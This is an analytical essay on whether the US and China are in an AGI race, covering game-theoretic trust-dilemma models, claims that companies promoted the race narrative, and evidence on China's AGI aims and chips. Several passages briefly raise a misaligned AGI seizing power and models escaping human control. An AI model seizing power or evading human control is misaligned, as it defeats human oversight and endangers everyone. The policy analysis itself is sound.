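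The historical record is mixed. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany responded with hostility. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one, and Baliga and Sjöström count this among the treaties he never intended to respect. They think the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere about the test ban treaty they signed in 1963.

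Talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by racing even if it knows the other will hold back. This would be true of AGI if the first developer gained lasting dominance, since a side that learned its rival planned to wait could win by racing. Researchers who describe the AGI race as a trust dilemma therefore have to show that winning alone is worth less to each side than mutual restraint.

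### Why winning might be self-defeating

People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if both assumptions are true, a country that raced would have to survive three dangers.

One risk is war. A superintelligence that could defeat any military could also overcome a nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps through cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centers. A rival that didn't understand the stakes might not attack, but it wouldn't be racing either, so there would be no need to race against it. A rival might also hold back because it didn't know how far the project had got, but a project that needed so much energy, equipment and staff would be hard to hide. Or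 it might hold back because it expected to win, but then it would have to be close behind, and the leader would have no spare time for safety. Good security also raises the risk of war, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing research has more reason to attack.

Another danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely if the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct. A country could gain such an advantage only if AI improved very rapidly, because other countries could keep pace with gradual improvement. Rapid improvement would leave little time to develop methods of control. Rendall and colleagues note that defeat and war are familiar risks of arms races but that this one is new. Citing Katja Grace's 2023 *TIME* essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, they warn that the AI itself could win.

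The last danger is a domestic coup, which superintelligence would make much easier. The few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country as well as over foreign armies. A democracy that raced to avoid domination by a foreign dictatorship could therefore become a dictatorship.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 to each state if neither races, 1 to each if both race, 2 to a state that races alone, and 0 to one that holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they think even very imperfect checks on compliance could sustain an agreement.

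That low threshold depends on holding back alone being only slightly worse than racing together. Yet Katzke and Futerman also assume that states see being at an adversary's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. If holding back alone were worth −20 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 72%. If a mutual race were also almost as bad, at −15, the threshold would fall to 38%. How much trust a state needs therefore depends heavily on how far joining a race would protect it from the worst outcomes.

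Katzke and Futerman accept that a state might knowingly gamble with human survival. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers losing control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it will build. It would prefer restraint only if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10%.

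### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with a prisoner's dilemma that represents the case for racing, then change one payoff at a time. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs more than on the exact numbers. The last column below is calculated from those numbers.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance of the rival's restraint needed |
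|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| Winning brings less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation brings more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

They lower the value of a mutual race because they see at least five routes to catastrophe:

- A misaligned AGI could take power.
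- People could misuse an AGI that obeyed them.
- A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Successive smaller disruptions could lead to collapse.
- People could gradually hand over control to AI because of competition.

Technical work on alignment would by itself prevent only a takeover by misaligned AI. A race also undermines that work. A test that reveals a dangerous system is of little use if the developer would lose too much by stopping, and if AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability.

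They give winning a lower value because dominance may require a very large lead. For example, AI at capability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29. Rivals could prevent that gap by stealing models or sabotaging the leader.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once winning is worth less. But in that version of the game, racing still never gives a worse payoff than holding back, and it gives a better one if the rival races. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation could reduce the danger of both catastrophe and war. The argument needs the two countries to do more than stop racing, because without shared rules or joint safety research they might not get all of this benefit.

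### A pause out of self-interest

Leonard Dung also co-authored a more detailed model, which appeared in May 2026. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine when pausing the development of superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause temporarily for safety, and a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first. If it does, its system is completely safe. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

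If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If it ends in catastrophe, each state loses C. The outcome also depends on which state is ahead and on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. The higher σ is, the less a lead in ability or the speed gained by cutting corners affects who wins.

Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and an average payoff of 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 82% and its average payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 if C exceeds about 1.6, so each state then does better to pause if its rival pauses. If the rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, and pausing is better than racing only if C exceeds about 8.9.

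Both states therefore race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses even if the other races. The model's formulas give these thresholds for equally capable states:

| W | σ | Pause if the rival pauses when C exceeds | Pause if the rival races when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
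| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A smaller prize makes restraint more attractive, and so does more uncertainty, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances.

In another situation in the model, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", reassurance cannot stop one side from racing. Suppose W is 1 and σ is 0.1 again, but one state is far enough ahead to win 90% of the time if both make the same choice. The leader prefers to pause if C is above about 1, whatever the follower does. If the leader pauses, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing, and will do so unless C is above about 3.7. When C is between those values, the follower races because the leader is pausing, so no promise from the leader would change its mind.

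Roussel and colleagues argue that a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite public warnings by leading researchers in 2023, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is better evidence about researchers and the public than about the governments that would have to pause. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence is properly aligned. Roussel and colleagues also say that the scope for a moratorium currently appears limited.

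### One rival that will not stop

The main objection to the trust-dilemma view is that it fails if even one capable rival would keep racing however much the others reassured it. Such a rival might not believe in the danger, might be overconfident in its engineers, or might value dominance above everything else. Those who held back would probably lose to it.

The problem grows with the number of developers. If each rival independently has a 5% chance of being committed, the chance that at least one is committed is 23% with five rivals and 40% with ten. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, although only those with a realistic chance of winning matter here. A rival's attitude can also change. Jervis points out that leaders who are content with the present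 situation cannot bind their successors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They reply that no real rival is certain to do so, and that a country's own choice affects what its rival does. In their final table, if the rival has a 20% chance of holding back whatever the country does, racing is worth 1.4 on average and holding back is worth 1. But if the country's restraint would raise that chance to 40%, holding back is worth 2 and is the better choice. Their reply is therefore strong only when the rival is undecided.

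Another reply comes from the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state should pause even if its rival is committed to racing, provided that a catastrophe would be bad enough. But a pause by one state offers little protection. In the example with equal states, it reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the state that races usually wins.

A country can also try to limit the harm from misplaced trust. Jervis gives the example of a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He thought the guarantee could make them more likely to stay, because nobody would need to rush out ahead of the others. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share their AI safety research even without an agreement, since no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United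 States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

Sharing safety research could make even a committed rival less dangerous, and it would signal a desire to avoid a race. But it addresses only the fear that the rival will be careless, and would not reassure someone who, like Amodei, fears an authoritarian government with full control of its AI.

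## The view that the race is a story told by those it serves

People who call the race unavoidable and people who blame mutual distrust agree that China is racing to build AGI, or would if it were frightened enough. A third group doubts that the United States and China are in a race at all. They think American companies and officials invented the race, or at least exaggerated it, and that many of those who repeat the story gain from it.

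### Talk of a race as a danger in itself

The academic debate goes back to two Cambridge researchers in late 2017, the year China's government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of the race narrative as well as the risks of an actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. Talk alone can have these effects, because a developer that wrongly fears a rival will cut the same tests as one whose fear is justified.

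Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the race rhetoric also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and states announcing ambitious goals. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, also warned that the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", but held that in practice a race had long since begun.

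Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. He wrote that the story of a US-China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date ...". A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, he argued, but the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West. He thought the real race to AGI was mainly among American companies. He and the researcher Kristy Loke repeated the argument in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China, and added that those companies use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" as a justification.

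This claim is about China's intentions, not how capable its developers are. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that found two Chinese models released in the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the best American ones. A company improving its models for commercial reasons might reach AGI even if its government never made that a goal. So even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that Beijing is not trying to win, an American developer could have less time than it would like.

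Ó hÉigeartaigh also saw a danger in the story's vagueness. Some people who want their country to win are thinking of superintelligence and a lasting advantage over every other nation. Others find that fanciful and want only to stay ahead in an important industry. The two groups can support the same policies without agreeing on what those policies are for, which makes it hard to design a stable treaty or a credible threat. He asked whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers had held very different ideas of what the bombs could do.

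### How companies used China in Washington

The most detailed evidence about who promoted the story is in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 investigation by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu. It draws on a study she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. The table lists some of the cases.

| Year | Who | The claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
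| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | American firms would fall behind it if Congress restricted work such as facial recognition | Fewer restrictions after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal |
| 2024 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | A California bill would let it take the lead in AI | Defeat of the bill, which required safety tests before release |
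| 2025 | OpenAI | American AI had to prevail over the Communist Party's "autocratic, authoritarian AI" | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, which Meta funds | Differing state laws would give it a chance to surge ahead | No patchwork of state AI laws |

Military suppliers made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale and the software company Palantir pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and the department's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The warnings may have helped the companies win this business, though the Pentagon might have bought much of this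 anyway.

The message about China changed with the politics. In 2018 Zuckerberg cited China to fend off regulation. By 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, cited it to call for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, senior officials in the Biden administration came to fear that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance, so they thought it vital to deny China advanced chips.

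Under Trump, several senior advisers doubted that AGI was close, and winning the race came to mean getting the world to use American technology. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a related shift from deregulation to industrial policy, in which the contest with China helps American firms win their own government's patronage.

As a result, people have used the same rivalry to defend opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports because China might otherwise build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the limits "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. People who agree about a threat can honestly disagree about the remedy, but each company's remedy also suits its business, so neither company's view is good independent evidence about China.

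Politicians of both parties have adopted the language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing where the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Most of Transformer's evidence was already public: advertisements, testimony, a campaign website, and OpenAI's comments on the government's AI plan, which mention China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. This is strong evidence that companies used China to argue for things they had other reasons to want, but much weaker evidence that they didn't believe what they were saying. The closest thing to evidence of disbelief is the 2017 episode, which the *New Yorker* first reported. One official eventually decided that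 Altman's Manhattan Project claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Much of this case also rests on the work of one person, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, the Wire China article and the study behind the investigation, and wrote the 2025 paper alone. The agreement among these sources is therefore not independent confirmation. In the investigation's favor, it criticizes people close to its publisher, Transformer. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organizations that the investigation credits with shaping Biden's chip policy.

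### How the story could come true

Transformer warns that the story of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. This would require public claims to shape American policy, China to see that policy as hostile, and China to respond by racing. There is good evidence for the first two steps but little for the third.

The link between these claims and policy is easy to document. In October 2022, the year after Schmidt's commission reported, the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 another official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Trump then rescinded Biden's order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies, and six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning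 the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes both actions as part of a drive to remove whatever might hold back AI development.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. The plan's first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is a single remark, but it describes how American officials who fear a careless China could help make it less careful by talking of a race, even if China's goals stay the same.

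In practice, China has responded by relying less on American technology. UTS (2025), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, reports that Beijing summoned Nvidia over a suspected capability in its chips, which the company denied, and predicts that China will push harder for self-sufficiency in chips and software. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

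None of this shows that China is trying to build AGI first. A country that loses access to foreign chips will want to make its own, whether for superintelligence or for factory robots. But self-sufficiency still matters to the race. If a mistaken belief about what China wanted led it to develop its own advanced chips, China would be more capable of joining a race later, and the United States would have lost its main means of slowing it down.

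It is also hard to say which country was reacting to the other. By Transformer's own account, American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so Americans who raised the alarm could fairly say they were responding to China. Critics can reply that many countries want to lead the world in a useful technology, and that Americans portrayed the plan as a bid for AGI and permanent dominance.

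### The Chinese reading of the slowdown calls

In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk all spoke in favor of slowing down. Chinese commentators asked who would benefit from this message, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh had asked about the opposite one.

The experts Qi interviewed for the *Global Times* saw no real conflict between the executives who wanted to slow down and the American officials who refused to. They said both groups wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said American companies wanted their rivals to slow down because their own lead was getting harder to keep, and predicted none of them would slow down. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought Americans assumed that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

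Two days later Global Times published a longer version of the argument, *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). Its reporters pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion in a public share sale. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that the call for restraint could make any future dip in revenue growth look like responsible leadership. Anthropic had also signed large contracts for computing power, including one with Amazon for more than $100 billion over ten years, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that established companies could afford stricter tests and audits more easily than newcomers.

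The state-run *Global Times* chose experts who agreed with one another, but the official response was similar. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering", and according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Beijing said they came from a "Cold War playbook". A reader in Beijing could reach this conclusion without being cynical. In his essay, Amodei asked China to accept limits on its pace, but he also asked the United States to keep restricting chip exports and to stop Chinese firms from distilling American models. Together, these requests make even a sincere proposal for mutual restraint look a lot like an attempt to hold China back.

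Chinese opinion varies, however. *Beyond the AI race*, a commentary from Tsinghua University's research center CISS, also rejects the language of a race, but it lists loss of control among the risks that no country can manage alone.

#### Asking for a slowdown from the front

Some American critics were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was then winning the race it wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two quarters running, was beating OpenAI, and was preparing to go public. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that the concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any part that got in its way. He concludes that the government, not the industry, should write and enforce the rules, a conclusion that would hold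 even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

Being ahead is weak evidence that a state asking for a pause is acting in bad faith, because an honest leader would ask at the same time as a cynical one. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state far in front prefers to pause at much lower levels of danger than the state behind it, because it expects to win without cutting corners.

The *Global Times* reporters proposed a different test, arguing that a company that truly wanted a slower pace would slow down itself. This test works if the company thinks restraint is best whatever its rivals do, but it fails in a trust dilemma, where a company can sincerely prefer that everyone hold back and still keep going until the others agree. A better test would be whether Anthropic accepts binding rules that burden it more than they burden its competitors.

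### What a motive can prove

When people profit from a claim, we should give less weight to the fact that they make it, but we shouldn't treat the claim as false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing to AGI. A company that wants subsidies would certainly say so if it were true, and would be 90% likely to say so if it were not. After hearing the company, the official should raise the estimate only to about 32%. If the official instead heard it from an observer with nothing to gain, who would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, the estimate should rise to about 79%. The company's motive makes its testimony very weak evidence, but only evidence about China could justify an estimate below 30%.

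Suspicion of motives also applies to every side of the debate. Nvidia earns more if Washington stops worrying about Chinese AI. Chinese state media would like the export controls to end. An observer who rejects every claim that benefits the speaker will have to reject the claim that there is a race, the denial of it and the call to slow down, without learning anything about China.

Sincerity is hard to judge from profits. After writing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He stands to gain if people believe him, but someone who sincerely believed the essay would have made the same investments.

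Some of the most influential believers in the race had little commercial interest in it. According to Transformer, one of the people behind the 2022 chip export controls was Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces the idea of using computing power as a chokepoint to people working on AI alignment. This view therefore fits the companies' lobbying better than it fits the export controls, which are probably the story's most important result. Officials who sincerely believe a mistaken story may also be harder to persuade than lobbyists, because changing their incentives would not change their minds.

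Rendall and colleagues allow for both kinds of teller. They compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The American fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union is a well-known example of such an error. These cases are a reason to check claims about China carefully, especially when the people making them control much of the evidence.

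Even a successful check can go out of date. If Altman's claim about a Chinese AGI project was false in 2017, that is little evidence about 2026, when the heads of several Chinese companies openly say they want to build AGI. American policy may have contributed to the change. If so, Ó hÉigeartaigh would be right about how the race began, but an American developer could still be right to fear a Chinese rival now.

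## Is China racing to build AGI?

Whether China is racing to build AGI depends partly on what "AGI" means and on who counts as China, since Chinese companies and the Chinese government talk about AGI in very different ways. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggests settling both questions before asking how seriously China takes AGI.

A Chinese developer could also want AGI without racing for it, if how fast and how carefully it worked didn't depend on what it expected American developers to do.

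### What the government says it wants

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, found only one mention of AGI in the 2017 plan that alarmed Washington, in a line about mathematical models and theories (*Does China care about AGI?*, 2026). Chan found no direct reference to AGI in AI Plus, the policy that the government announced in 2024 and expanded in August 2025. AI Plus aims to get people and businesses to use AI, and its best-known target is to bring AI into 90% of the economy by 2030 (The Star, *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*, 2026).

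The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". It appeared in the official account of a 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership. A *People's Daily* article then explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, as opposed to specialized AI. Chan concludes that Beijing means something more modest by the term than Americans mean by AGI. But the article also calls it "strong AI" and describes a system that generalizes as people do, which is close to the American idea.

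The Five-Year Plan that China adopted in March 2026 calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) points out that the plan lists AGI separately from "general-purpose large models", which makes it harder to translate the term as something more modest than "AGI". But the newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls the phrase deliberately cautious, because "exploring" implies neither a date nor confidence in any one method. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious,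 not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is about to change everything.

China's newer policies still focus on using AI. In September 2026, the industry ministry published a plan to spread AI coding tools and development platforms to more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028 (*China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge*, 2026). The following month, China's cabinet called for innovation driven by applications, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). In November, the state newspaper *Guangming Daily* published *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (Fan, 2026), an essay on what kind of AGI society needs. Fan, who works at a research center under the industry ministry, argued that people should want AGI only if they can trace what it does, limit it and correct its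 mistakes.

Five-Year Plans are better evidence of China's intentions than speeches, because they guide budgets, regulation and the incentives of officials. A government could secretly race to build the first AGI, but it would then be telling most of its officials to work on something else.

Chan offers several explanations for this lack of urgency. Chinese technologists are less sure than Americans that today's methods will lead to AGI, and they expect it to take longer. Officials see AI as a technology that countries can use well or badly, like electricity or the internet, rather than a race that one of them can win. Many people in China also expect the country to catch up quickly if the United States gets to AGI first. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, gives the example of electric cars, where Chinese companies adopted a proven technology and then outdid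 their foreign competitors.

A country that expects to lose little by coming second has little reason to hurry, as in the RAND model. But China's restraint would then depend on its leaders continuing to expect this. If they came to think that the first country to automate AI research would pull permanently ahead, they would have reason to race.

### What Chinese companies say they are building

In September 2025, The Wire China contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. That month, in a speech about Alibaba's path to AGI, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the industry now regarded AGI as a certainty, and that AI would go on to become a superintelligence able to improve itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot AI after his mission to reach AGI.

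Some of this may be meant for investors. Afra argues in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* that Wu believes what he says. The newsletter ChinaTalk, which republished the column, agreed that he seemed sincere but attributed more of the change in tone to the rise in Alibaba's share price. Both could be true, and Alibaba could still build AGI even if its motive were to please shareholders.

Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, thinks China's companies and the state should be considered together. In what China calls its "new national system", the state builds computing centers, pays for research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. On this view, officials can care about AGI while leaving the talk about it to the companies. Johnson treats Wu's speech as a sign that the Party now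 considers general intelligence attainable and necessary.

A chief executive's speech is not enough evidence for this. China's leaders have met the founders of the AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax, but they would do that whether they wanted AGI or just a successful industry. The state's spending is better evidence for Johnson's view. Beijing has a state-run institute devoted to reaching AGI by imitating the brain, and there are others in Chongqing and Hefei. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, describes AGI projects in Wuhan that expose AI to real-world problems. China is therefore funding AGI research, but it has spread the money across several cities and methods, whereas a crash program would concentrate it.

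Qian gives another reason not to be reassured by official language. Many Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body, or at least extensive experience of the physical world. Zhang Peng, who runs the developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), describes a loop in which an AI "brain" acts through hands and feet, sees what happens and learns from it. This would be much slower than the route leading American companies have in mind, in which AI writes the code for better AI. People who think of AGI as Zhang does may therefore not use the term for work that an American would consider a step towards AGI.

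Qian gives two examples. In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that trains on records of its own tool use and that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented this work as a contribution to AI Plus. In February 2026, MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, the American term for AI that builds better AI.

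Chinese developers have since become more open about it. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". So an American company that expects AGI to come from automated AI research has some Chinese rivals working on the same thing, regardless of what is in the Five-Year Plan. This doesn't show that those rivals are hurrying because of the Americans. They also compete with one another, and they would want AI that writes code even if they had no interest in AGI.

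### How far behind China is

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Alibaba, one of the largest investors in China, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, or about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure.

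Computing power is harder to compare. China's official total was 2,185 EFLOPS, or 2,185 quintillion calculations a second, at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). That total covers the whole country, but a developer can train a model only on the chips it controls. Outsiders also can't easily check the figure. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article, says nobody has a confident estimate of China's AI computing power, because satellite photos of data centers don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used.

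Despite this disadvantage, Chinese models are close behind. Chan testified that the best of them trailed the best American models by several months or more. In March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026).

Estimates of the gap are hard to compare. Chan estimates it in time, while Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports a 2.7% gap in performance. A model can nearly match another on average but be well behind in one field. Developers can also prepare their models for well-known tests.

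Measuring the gap in months can also be misleading. Suppose the best American score rises by 12 points a year and the best Chinese model is three points, or three months, behind. If American progress doubled to 24 points a year, the same three points would amount to only six weeks. China would seem to be catching up even though the difference in ability hadn't changed.

Chan attributes the small gap to several causes:

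- Chinese developers use designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and they store numbers less precisely, so they need less computing power.
- They train on the outputs of American models.
- They probably use some smuggled chips, and they rent computing power abroad.

He thinks that copying outputs can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese researchers have made advances of their own. If he is right, American developers can't count on Chinese progress stopping whenever theirs does.

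These comparisons don't show that China is only months from winning, though, because they cover only finished models that companies have released. If automated research is the way to AGI, a developer will need enormous computing power to run thousands of AI researchers at once, and computing power is China's greatest weakness. Chan told the committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI".

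He believes China is competing instead to make AI cheap to run, get people to use it, and put it into cars, phones and robots. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he points out that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Airbnb's chief executive has said that his company's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's model because it is good, fast and cheap. A Chinese lead in these commercial races gives American companies a reason to lower their prices, but not to do less safety testing.

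### What American export controls have done

Chan calls one Chinese effort "Manhattan Project-like", but its aim is to make advanced chips without foreign help. He traces its urgency to American restrictions. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese company TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The Biden administration then imposed chip controls in 2022 and 2023.

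Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese manufacturers had 41% of it, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and a smaller manufacturer, Cambricon, planned to make 500,000. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity. Chinese factories also produce many defective chips because they have to use older machines.

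Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term. In 2014, long before the controls, China was already aiming to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030, so it would have tried to replace Nvidia eventually. The controls made this more urgent, and loosening them has not reduced the urgency. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers.

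Qian argues that a shortage of chips gives Chinese researchers a reason to favor theories of AGI in which computing power isn't decisive and China's factories and robots are an advantage. If so, American policy has steered China away from the kind of race American companies are running, while also pushing it to make its own chips.

American technology may have done more than American policy to change the Chinese government's thinking. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, worried the government and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In June 2026, a co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year. This is some evidence of racing in the strict sense, because Chinese developers changed what they were working on in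 response to an American rival. But they were seeking a particular ability rather than AGI, and they could want it for defense.

The timing of such a change also matters. The American policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Qian quotes, was relieved in late 2025 that China did not seem convinced of AGI's importance, but he worried about what would happen if it became convinced late. A government that believed it was far behind in a contest it had to win might take much greater risks than one that had been competing all along.

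### How careful China would be

Chinese leaders increasingly say that AI could escape human control. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. In November, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on the website of the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI, calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But the journal did not call for slowing down, and some readers took the article as the journal's own opinion, not a change of policy.

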